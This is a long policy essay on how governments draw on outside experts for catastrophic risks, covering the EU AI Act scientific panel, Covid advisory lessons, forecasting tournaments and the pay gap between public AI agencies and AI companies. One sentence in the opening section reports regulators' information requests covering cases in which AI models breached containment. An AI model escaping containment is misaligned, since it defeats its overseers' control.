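The EU's scientific panel on AI is much newer. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of its 60 members in June 2026, for two-year terms. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, sends the panel questions, and national authorities can submit theirs through the office. For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead expert and two contributors, whom it pays if the AI Office requested the work. The panel can also act on its own. If a majority of members vote for a "qualified alert" about a model, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to take action. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025)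 provides no fee for preparing an unrequested alert, so the experts may be unpaid for their most urgent work.

Members of the AI Act scientific panel may not work for an AI company, or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. That rule excludes the people who know the newest models best, although a few members, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The panel partly makes up for this by helping the AI Office decide what to demand from the companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, and then contributed questions to the office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment. Nobody can yet say how good the panel's advice is, since its members first met in person in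 late November.

### Before the pandemic, outsiders shared the blind spot

British ministers had plenty of outside advice before 2020 but still prepared for the wrong disease. They had planned mainly for influenza, and that plan shaped the early response to Covid-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*.

The UK Covid inquiry's first report (Module 1), published in July 2024, blamed groupthink among officials, experts and ministers. It called this "a systemic flaw", as quoted in Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. Ministers did not receive a broad enough range of scientific opinion and did not question what they received. Advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, according to The Independent's summary of the findings.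 Adding more experts from the same circle to answer the same questions would not have fixed this.

Officials also failed to act on what they had already learned. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly exposed the same gaps, including in testing, contact tracing and surge capacity in hospitals and social care. Outside advisers can point out such gaps, but officials have to spend years closing them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* attributes the inaction partly to staff turnover and partly to emergencies that pulled people off long-term work. The Cabinet Office had shifted resources in this way for at least 32 events since 2009. The largest was Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the EU without a deal, although ministers argued that it also left Britain with better stocks of medicines and thousands of extra staff.

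The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* recommended bringing in "red teams", groups of outside experts who challenge the government's plans, and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months. In her statement on the report, the chair, Heather Hallett, gave most weight to a single independent body, set up by law, that would consult widely and advise the government on preparedness. A red team would cost little and could start quickly. The best argument for also having a permanent body is that someone would need to receive the red team's criticism and keep pressing for an answer.

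### SAGE under pressure

The second report, published in November 2025, is less critical of the scientists. Hallett found that SAGE produced high-quality advice under intense pressure and needed no fundamental change. But the group had been designed for short emergencies, and two years of continuous work exposed several weaknesses.

The first participants were people whom Vallance and Whitty could identify quickly. Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeler on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that this made its advice less robust. Whitty replied that inviting every possible group to a meeting would leave less time to challenge the science. Hallett accepted that risk but still wanted participants from a wider range of disciplines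 and backgrounds.

The biggest gap was in economics, which SAGE's job did not cover. The Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. It never estimated the full cost of a lockdown, and when it warned ministers in September 2020 that a short one would be "catastrophic", it gave no analysis of what would happen without one. Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury already had the skills, a belief Hallett judged to be misplaced.

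Ministers and officials also wasted some of the expertise they had by asking poor questions. Vallance said the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, which left SPI-M-O swamped with requests to model very specific policies. Some of the early questions put to the behavioral scientists were too vague to answer. Departments also went directly to the sub-groups, sometimes with almost impossible deadlines.

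The advisers often did not know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said the modelers were slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because they were unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. At the time, ministers were telling the public that they were "following the science", and variations of that phrase appeared at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between March 17 and April 17.

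Once SAGE had an answer, its minutes gave ministers one agreed view and left out dissent. One participant estimated that this process took two days at most. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, warned that it narrowed the options and steered policy in a particular direction. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He said a prime minister faced with a range of opinions would ask his top advisers which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett sided broadly with Van-Tam but wants future minutes to state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and offer a range of options. That seems a sensible compromise because it would preserve the disagreement without asking a minister to settle it.

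Ministers also misread some of the advice, treating worst-case scenarios as forecasts and then using them to justify the second lockdown in October 2020. When the worst did not happen, newspapers and politicians attacked the modelers for getting their "predictions" wrong.

Some of the scientists' own judgments were also wrong, for reasons unrelated to what ministers asked. Key advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and overestimated their ability to control it, according to the BBC. Pym reported in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by March 12, 2020, but the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how far it had spread. They needed test results to find out, and more epidemiologists would not have helped much.

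*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022), an article in the journal *Contemporary Social Science*, argues instead that Britain had strong experts and a sophisticated advisory system, but that its government failed at critical times to take enough account of the evidence. The earlier criticism fits early March 2020, when the advice lagged behind events, while this one fits September 2020, when SAGE's scientists favored a short lockdown and the prime minister chose weaker measures.

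### The cost to the advisers

SAGE depended on goodwill far more than its organizers had planned. Van-Tam recalled working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired a sub-group, said some in government seemed to forget that the outside scientists had day jobs, and that universities were paid far less than the time was worth. In Wales, Michael Gravenor's modeling team at Swansea University worked unpaid until August 2021. An official review, published in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), had already called the demands "unsustainable in the long term".

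Many advisers also received abuse and threats. Whitty needed police protection for nine months after an assault in a London park. Devi Sridhar, a public health professor who advised the Scottish government for free, received death threats. She told the inquiry she did not know whether she would do it again, which should worry a government that relies on volunteers for extra help in a crisis.

Hallett recommended a register of willing experts, refreshed through open calls, and standard terms covering expected hours, security advice and payment for time away from their main jobs. The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it already keeps a register and will improve how it chooses people, but that open calls are a longer-term ambition because of the work of handling applications. By 2027 it will write guidance on when it might compensate the universities, institutions and companies whose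 staff spend a lot of time on a long emergency, but this does not commit it to paying the advisers themselves.

### Why the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, created in April 2020, used outsiders quite differently, to choose vaccines that were still in development, buy them and help get them made. Its chair, Kate Bingham, had spent her career as a venture capitalist choosing which biotech companies to fund. She took the job unpaid for about six months and reported directly to the prime minister. Other members had run drug companies or built vaccine factories, and they worked alongside civil servants who knew government procurement.

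By early December 2020, the British government had contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and preliminary agreements for two more, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2 and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later.

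Bingham did not get there by predicting which vaccine would succeed. Writing in *The Lancet* in October 2020, she warned that many of the candidates, and possibly all of them, could fail. The taskforce bought a portfolio instead. Suppose each of seven candidates had a one in five chance of working, and that their fates were independent. The chance that at least one would work is then

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%

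compared with 20% for a single candidate. In reality, vaccines built in the same way can fail for the same reason, so the taskforce spread its choices over four types. It needed specialists to judge which candidates were credible, whether a company could really manufacture at scale, and what contract terms a supplier would accept. Those are questions that people in the industry answer for a living, and clinical trials would show within months whether they had chosen well.

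The taskforce also had one goal, a large budget and access to the prime minister. SAGE's members, by contrast, had to advise on schools, hospitals and public behavior, often without knowing what the government wanted, and had no power to make decisions. But the taskforce is only one case, and it had some luck, since two very different types of vaccine worked at the first attempt. In 2021 the government canceled its order from one supplier, Valneva, before the company's vaccine had been approved. Bingham's expertise came from her background in drug investment, which prompted questions about conflicts of interest.

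### How well experts forecast

Neither SAGE nor the taskforce is a clean test of whether experts can predict disasters. To test that, researchers have to collect many probabilistic forecasts in advance and wait to see what happens.

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists forecasting in their own field did no better than experts from other fields who followed the news. About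 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened.

Tetlock found that knowledge helped, since the experts clearly beat undergraduates who had only brief summaries to go on. But the extra knowledge that separates a specialist from a well-informed outsider added very little. How people thought mattered more. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, though journalists preferred to quote the second group.

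The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, then paid for a much larger contest. From 2011 to 2015, university-led teams competed to forecast the answers to about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Most questions closed within a year. IARPA graded the forecasts by Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

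Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Each year the team called its top 2% or so of forecasters superforecasters, and they generally continued to forecast well in later years. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

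The superforecasters' tournament results are good evidence that careful generalists can forecast the near future well, but only weak evidence that they forecast better than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. The popular claim that superforecasters beat those analysts by about 30% rests on a comparison with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that much of the difference may come from how the two groups' forecasts were combined.

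### Forecasting the end of the world

In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues applied the method to catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments as well as accuracy. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). A "catastrophe" meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

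| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters. The specialists may have understood the dangers better, or people who already think AI may end the world may be more likely to become specialists in AI risk. The superforecasters had developed their skills on questions where it usually helps to start by assuming that little will change.

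Participants made their AI forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked some of the short-term ones in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened by the summer of 2025 on three standard AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

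| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions that the institute could score, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both, for instance, expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The four AI questions are also not independent tests, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would spoil all four answers. The results still give a government some reason to ask AI specialists, rather than good general forecasters, how quickly AI is likely to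 improve over the next few years, although the specialists' forecasts would also have left it unprepared.

### Understanding a system and predicting a disaster

Many people who work on catastrophic risks object that none of this scoring is much help in judging advice about rare disasters, and they have a strong case. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. If ten years pass without one, the first adviser gave that outcome a probability of about 99% (0.999¹⁰) and the second about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so the evidence favors the first by only 1.09 to 1. A century without a catastrophe would favor the first by only about 2.5 to 1.

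Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to catastrophes. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of elections but not from hundreds of engineered pandemics. The follow-up to the 2022 tournament found no link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A minister therefore cannot rely on a good forecasting record to decide whether to believe 0.38% or the specialists' 3%. By the same reasoning, poor short-term scores do not discredit the specialists' warnings, but the specialists also cannot prove that their higher estimates are right.

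The evidence for relying on outsiders is much better when the question is how something works. Hallett distinguishes "what will" questions, such as how many cases there will be next week, from "what if" questions, such as how many patients will need intensive care if schools close. Epidemiologists can answer the second kind even if they could not have predicted the year a new virus would appear. The taskforce's members knew what could go wrong in a vaccine factory. A chip engineer can say which hospital equipment would fail first in a blockade of Taiwan without knowing whether China will impose one.

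Experts' knowledge is limited when the answer depends on what people decide. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the inquiry that very few models try to predict how the public will change its behavior, because nobody understands this well enough. An expert on viruses can therefore lack expertise on lockdowns, so a government should ask which part of an answer comes from the adviser's own field.

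Governments need probabilities to decide what to prepare for. They can reasonably ask several groups, including good generalists, and report any disagreement instead of averaging the answers. Sometimes the disagreement will not matter much. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' 12% would be about 0.8% in any five years and the superforecasters' 2.1% about 0.14%. The lower figure would fall into the bottom band of the British risk register and the higher one into the next band up. Either would justify cheap precautions against an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people. It is harder to decide on an expensive measure that makes sense only at the higher figure, because ministers must judge whose reasoning is better, and nobody's forecasting record can settle that.

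## The pay gap between public agencies and technology firms

A government that wants its own staff to judge competing arguments has to hire people who know the subject, and salary is usually the first obstacle. Public bodies generally set the pay for a post before they know who will fill it, and managers have little room to raise it for an outstanding candidate, whereas AI companies bid for individuals. This matters little for most civil service jobs, but the pay gap has become enormous for the few people who can evaluate a new AI model.

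### How governments set pay

Most white-collar employees of the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. The grade depends on the job's duties and the step mainly on length of service. A recruit who starts at step 1 normally needs 18 years to reach step 10. The government then adds a percentage that varies with local wages. Kupor (2025), the head of the federal personnel office, told agencies in the memo *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* that base rates would rise by 1% in 2026 and that the local percentages would stay the same. The unofficial site My Federal Retirement projects no rise for 2027.

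By law, General Schedule pay cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That ceiling is $197,200 in 2026. In the Dallas area, grade 15 pay starts at $160,836 and rises by about $5,360 a step to $193,005 at step 7, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200, though step 10 would pay about $209,000 without the ceiling. In the San Francisco area, where many AI specialists live, local wages are so high that grade 15 officials reach the ceiling at step 3.

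The ceiling on government salaries causes what economists call pay compression, in which people with very different skills and responsibilities earn nearly the same. The best-paid grade 14 official in Dallas earns $177,762, only 10% less than the best-paid official in grade 15. The ceiling affects only people at the top of the scale, including scarce specialists, and makes no difference to an office manager whose market wage is $90,000.

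The US Department of Commerce, which includes the AI testing center CAISI, groups the 15 grades into five broad bands for many of its staff. This gives managers more freedom to start a good recruit on a higher salary, but the top band has the same $197,200 ceiling, according to the department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026).

An agency can pay somewhat more by creating a senior scientific post. The salary ranges from $151,661 to $228,000, but the maximum is $209,600 if the agency lacks a certified system for appraising performance. Bonuses help only a little, because total annual pay is capped at $253,100 for most employees and at $292,300, the vice president's salary, for senior staff under a certified system. The personnel office can also approve a higher salary for a critical post after consulting the White House budget office, but anything above $253,100 needs the president's approval,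 which an official is unlikely to get for a single engineer.

### How AISI pays more than the civil service scale

British departments set a salary range for each grade, within limits that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office control. AISI gets around these ranges with an allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, sought people to attack the safeguards on AI models and offered these packages:

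| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Staff receive the allowance in the same paycheck as their base salary and can spend it however they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. For employees, the allowance differs from salary mainly in that it doesn't count toward their pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 at level 7. The same percentage of the full £145,000 would be about £42,000.

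The allowance lets the government nearly double a specialist's pay without changing the pay scale for everyone else. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the allowance accounts for the entire difference in pay. The government can also reduce an allowance more easily than a salary if AI skills become less scarce.

The top package has not grown recently. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also offered £145,000 in a 2025 advert for a level 7 *Software Engineer*, made up of a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. AISI has since raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. A recruit at that level gets a slightly better pension but no more take-home pay than a year earlier, while pay at the companies has kept rising. Treasury guidance from 2018 required a minister to approve salaries of £150,000 or more, which may explain why AISI kept the package just below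 that figure.

AISI still pays well compared with similar employers in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for AI and data science, advertised a fixed-term research engineering post in its defense and security program at £45,505 to £51,241. AISI's most junior technical staff earn at least £65,000.

The EU AI Office pays new specialists much less. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call that closed in September, was for about 40 posts expected in 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers and support staff, if the budget allows. The skills sought include testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and studying how they work internally. Recruits get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

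The call lists no salary, but a vacancy in another Commission department offers the same staff group basic pay of €4,449 to €5,034 a month, or about €53,000 to €60,000 a year before tax and allowances, according to EU Jobs Aggregator. These appear to be the entry rates, and experienced recruits can start higher. Most people who move to Belgium for the job also receive an extra 16%, and EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax. Even with these benefits, a newly recruited specialist earns a fraction of what the companies the office supervises pay.

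### What AI companies pay

Frontier AI companies pay their staff in salary, bonuses and shares. They usually promise the shares when they hire someone and hand them over gradually, often over four years. Shares an employee has earned are "vested", and an employee who leaves normally loses the rest.

Even without shares, the salaries are well above public ceilings. Anthropic has advertised a safety research post at $315,000 to $340,000 a year, and the bottom of that range was 60% above the General Schedule ceiling. It offered $500,000 to $850,000 for a senior post building training environments for AI models. Both posts also came with shares.

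Bonuses vary much more. CTech reported that OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to research and engineering staff in 2025, some of them worth several million dollars.

Shares are the largest part of the average pay package. Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. They came to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of that year, or $107,000 per worker per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The company had about 5,300 employees that quarter, and $1.1 billion of the total was for shares, according to *Anthropic's Staff Costs Revealed* (Yang, 2026, in Chinese). At that rate, a full year would come to about $830,000 per employee in shares and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, the most of any technology startup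 in history, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

These averages don't describe a typical employee. They combine salespeople and lawyers with star researchers, and a few very large awards raise them. But they are probably the best available guide to the scale of the competition:

| Post | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| US General Schedule, grade 15 | Up to $197,200 |
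| US senior scientific post | $151,661–$228,000 |
| AISI technical specialist | £65,000–£145,000, plus pension |
| EU contract agent, graduate entry rates | About €53,000–€60,000, plus allowances |
| Anthropic safety researcher | $315,000–$340,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic senior engineer | $500,000–$850,000, plus shares |
| Average cost of an Anthropic employee | About $1.28 million, including $830,000 in shares |

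News coverage often features much bigger pay packages. In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Only a handful of people get offers like that, and no government is likely to compete for those people.

Wealth is more widespread at Anthropic. The EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculated an average of $43.9 million per worker by multiplying the 2.8 billion shares underlying outstanding employee awards by the offer price of $83 and dividing by 5,300 workers. That figure is gross. Everyone owes tax, and most of the awards are options, whose holders must pay a set price for each share before they can sell it. The wealth is also very unevenly distributed. At least 400 early employees have stakes worth $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic's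 IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026).

Most of that money comes from having joined when the shares were cheap. Someone who joins today gets shares at today's price, so a government trying to hire a new graduate competes with the yearly package rather than the $43.9 million. To hire someone who already works at the company, it must also compete with whatever part of that money has not yet vested.

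### What a researcher gives up

Take a researcher who earns $1 million a year at an AI company, made up of $350,000 in cash and $650,000 in vesting shares. A government agency offers a post at $195,000, close to the General Schedule ceiling, for two years. The researcher would give up

2 × ($1,000,000 − $195,000) = $1.61 million

If taxes took 45% of the difference, the loss would still be about $890,000. The researcher could also lose shares due to vest after the two years. If one more year of the original grant remained and the company did not replace it when the researcher came back, the pre-tax loss would rise by $650,000 to $2.26 million.

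The cost also depends on the share price. If the price doubled as soon as the researcher left, the two years in government would cost $2.91 million, without counting the extra year of shares. If it halved, they would cost $960,000. People who work at AI companies tend to believe that the price will rise, or they would probably have gone elsewhere, so the sacrifice may look larger to them than to an outsider.

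Raising the salary would help much less than one might expect. The table shows what people on different incomes would gain or lose over two years if the agency could pay $292,300, the highest total that the ordinary federal limits allow.

| Current yearly pay | Post at $195,000 | Post at $292,300 |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Gains $90,000 | Gains $285,000 |
| $250,000 | Loses $110,000 | Gains $85,000 |
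| $400,000 | Loses $410,000 | Loses $215,000 |
| $1,000,000 | Loses $1,610,000 | Loses $1,415,000 |

The higher salary removes only 12% of the millionaire researcher's loss. For someone earning $250,000, perhaps a software engineer outside the frontier companies or a well-paid professor, it turns a loss into a gain. A government that raises its salary ceiling should therefore expect to attract more people in the second group but still struggle to hire those in the first.

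### Why average pay gaps are misleading

Broad comparisons of public and private pay suggest a much smaller problem. In *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared workers with similar jobs, experience and other characteristics. The answer depended heavily on education:

| Highest qualification | Federal wages compared with private | Wages and benefits combined |
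|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 17% higher | 40% higher |
| Bachelor's degree | 10% lower | 5% higher |
| Professional degree or doctorate | 29% lower | 22% lower |

The CBO's figures fit pay compression, since the government pays relatively well at the bottom and badly at the top. But they greatly understate the gap for AI specialists, because the 29% figure covers dentists, historians and lawyers as well as people with doctorates in machine learning. If that gap applied to the researcher on $1 million, the federal post would pay $710,000.

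An average pay gap can also look tolerable when a few people face a huge gap and everyone else faces none. Imagine an agency that pays 980 of its 1,000 staff $120,000 each, the same as a company would, and pays the other 20, who are AI specialists, $195,000 each when companies would pay them $1 million. Its total pay bill is 12% below the market. A minister who sees only that figure might conclude that a good pension makes up for the difference. The pension leaves the 980 better off than they would be at a company, but it is far too small to close the gap for the 20 specialists.

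Britain's *State of Digital Government Review*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025, found that pay was roughly a third below the private sector for some specialist roles, such as the technical architects who design how a department's computer systems fit together. In the civil service's 2024 digital and data recruitment campaigns, about half of the posts went unfilled.

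That is strong evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence that pay is the cause, because slow or badly designed recruitment can also leave posts empty. The review also mainly covered people who build and run ordinary government systems. An architect who takes a pay cut of a third gets some of it back in pension and job security, but no public pension comes close to making up the 80% cut taken by the AI researcher in the example.

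### South Korea's unfilled AI posts

In 2026 South Korea tried to hire AI developers at civil service pay rates. The government reported a plan in March for a new unit in the Ministry of Science and ICT, and set the unit up in July to build AI services for the public, such as agents that help people deal with government offices. Like their counterparts in many governments, officials were tired of outsourcing software and wanted to build it themselves. The unit does not work on catastrophic risk, but it was looking for experienced AI engineers, whom a risk unit would also need.

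In August, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) advertised 26 posts in the unit's first call. Most were for developers, with a few for infrastructure, security and planning. Contracts would run until the end of September 2028, with a possible extension. Candidates had six days in early September to apply, by registered mail or in person. The outside developers were to make up about 43% of the unit's staff, according to *Former Kakao Vice President to Head Public AI Service Unit* (An, 2026, in Korean).

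The ministry chose 11 people, but four withdrew, so it expected only seven to start, according to parliamentary budget review documents that Seo (2026) obtained and reported on in *Opposition Seeks to Cut AI Innovation Unit's Entire Budget* (in Korean). Those seven would fill 27% of the posts.

People in the industry blamed the pay. For 23 of the 26 posts, the normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won (about $70,000). Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of 106.64 million won in early 2025, according to the recruitment platform Wanted Lab, and some at large companies made about 200 million won including incentives. An unnamed industry source told Seo that only someone with a strong sense of duty to the country would have much reason to apply.

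Pay is a plausible explanation, but the figures are not conclusive. Very experienced developers earned, on average, not much more than the pay ceiling, so many younger ones would have lost little by applying. The gap was large mainly for people who could get jobs at the biggest companies. The contract lasted only about two years, the application window was short, and the requirement to send forms by registered mail may have given software engineers doubts about the AI unit. The reports do not give the four successful candidates' reasons for withdrawing or the number of applicants.

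Seo found that the unit's operating budgets for 2026 and 2027 contained only 686 million won for staff, enough to pay seven people about 98 million won each for one year. Unless the ministry had more money for salaries elsewhere, it could not have afforded 26 developers at close to the market rate.

The ministry tried again in November. It advertised 19 posts, the same number that the first round had left empty, and planned to announce the results in December, according to Kim (2026), in *Government to Hire 19 More Outside Experts for Public AI Unit* (in Korean). By then the unit had a well-known leader, Kim Se-woong, a former vice president of the internet company Kakao, who might make it more attractive to applicants.

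The first round had already led opposition politicians to demand that parliament cut the unit's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.77 billion won. Kim Jang-gyeom, a lawmaker from the People Power Party, argued that the unit duplicated existing projects with private companies and could not fill its posts. The parliamentary budget office had also noted the overlap. On November 17 a budget subcommittee postponed its decision. Candidates in the second round therefore had to consider both a low salary and the risk that the unit would soon have no money.

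### Is pay decisive?

AISI's experience suggests that a public body can recruit excellent people without matching company pay. It has attracted people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although none of its advertised packages exceeds £145,000. That is about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, slightly below the American ceiling.

AISI offers other benefits to make up for its lower pay. Its adverts emphasize the mission of making advanced AI safe and the freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Staff can publish and can test models from several competing companies before release, which nobody at a single company can do. They also work close to the prime minister's office, so a good result may quickly change policy. These claims come from job adverts and should be discounted accordingly, but people who left higher-paying jobs for AISI must have wanted something other than money.

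This evidence comes only from people who accepted jobs, and there is no public count of those who saw the salary and never applied. AISI also pays more than ordinary civil service salaries. A level 7 researcher gets almost twice the base salary of £74,605, and nobody knows how many would have joined for the base salary alone. AISI also benefits from being in London, because British researchers can join without moving to California.

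Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal both praise AISI on its careers page, which lists them as the institute's former chief scientist and former research director. Two departures prove little, since senior people leave every kind of employer for many reasons. But a sense of mission may keep someone in a lower-paid job for two or three years and not for ten, especially once they have children or a mortgage.

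The non-financial attractions can disappear, too. The White House's request to withhold new models from AISI threatened both the institute's testing and one of its best arguments for working there, which is early access to those models. Researchers will accept a large pay cut for that access, but only a much smaller one without it.

The best experimental evidence on public pay comes from a very different labor market. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a Mexican government program that hired community development workers. The program offered 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests, and more of the people who received offers accepted them. Applicants at the better-paying sites were also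 no less motivated by public service, although some people worry that high salaries attract candidates who care mainly about money. However, the higher salary was only a third more than the lower one, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the alternative job pays five times as much.

Pay is probably decisive for some people but not for others. A young researcher with no shares, or an academic who would earn more in government, can choose a job mainly for the work. Someone with a family, a large mortgage and $2 million in unvested shares may have to turn down even a very interesting public post.

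Some people have already made enough money to ignore the salary. Kate Bingham ran the Vaccine Taskforce unpaid, and Anthropic's share sale has made many more people rich enough to do the same. Palazzolo asks in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether they will leave. If many do, governments may have an unusual chance to recruit people who recently worked on frontier models, although the recruits' remaining shares could create a conflict of interest.

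### Objections to paying specialists more

Colleagues may resent technical allowances. Of two AISI employees with the same £74,605 base salary, a level 7 researcher is paid £70,395 more than someone with no allowance, who may manage a larger team or carry more responsibility. Other specialists will then ask for allowances, and an epidemiologist or a nuclear inspector could make a good case. A government can limit this by demanding evidence of what employers offer for each skill, but it will have to refuse some people who are also valuable. Leaving posts empty is also unfair to colleagues, who have to do the work or answer for its absence.

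High official salaries also make voters angry. In September 2024 the BBC reported that Sue Gray, chief of staff to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, earned £170,000, about £3,000 more than he did. The story dominated political news for days, and Gray resigned within three weeks, saying that commentary about her job risked becoming a distraction. Members of the US Congress, who have earned $174,000 a year since 2009, would have to defend a vote to pay an engineer three times their own salary.

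Taxpayers' anger over high government salaries has a reason beyond envy. A company's owners can stop it from overpaying its engineers, but taxpayers have no such choice about public salaries, so they have good reason to want those salaries published and firmly limited. Their representatives can defend a few well-paid posts with a clear purpose more easily than a general pay rise. It would help if the government said in advance what the posts are for and what a contractor would charge for the same work.

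Governments also risk starting a bidding war they cannot win. Paying the 20 specialists in the imaginary agency the full $1 million each would cost an extra $16.1 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on its staff every day, and staff costs were only 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company could easily respond if a government raised its offer.

But $16.1 million is not much for a national government either. O'Brien and colleagues argue that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be too expensive for the federal government, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. They are right about the ceilings, but their claim about cost is more doubtful. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, a standing team of 200 would cost about $257 million a year, more than twice the $100 million in the earlier example. That would be hard to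 justify if the team spent most of its time waiting for a crisis. A team of 20 that tested models and checked outside advice every week would cost about $26 million a year, which the United States could afford if Congress wanted to.

A government can hire enough good people without matching the companies' pay, as long as the pay cut is small enough that they will accept it for the sake of the work. AISI seems to have managed this for at least some researchers, with an allowance that costs far less than a full market package would.

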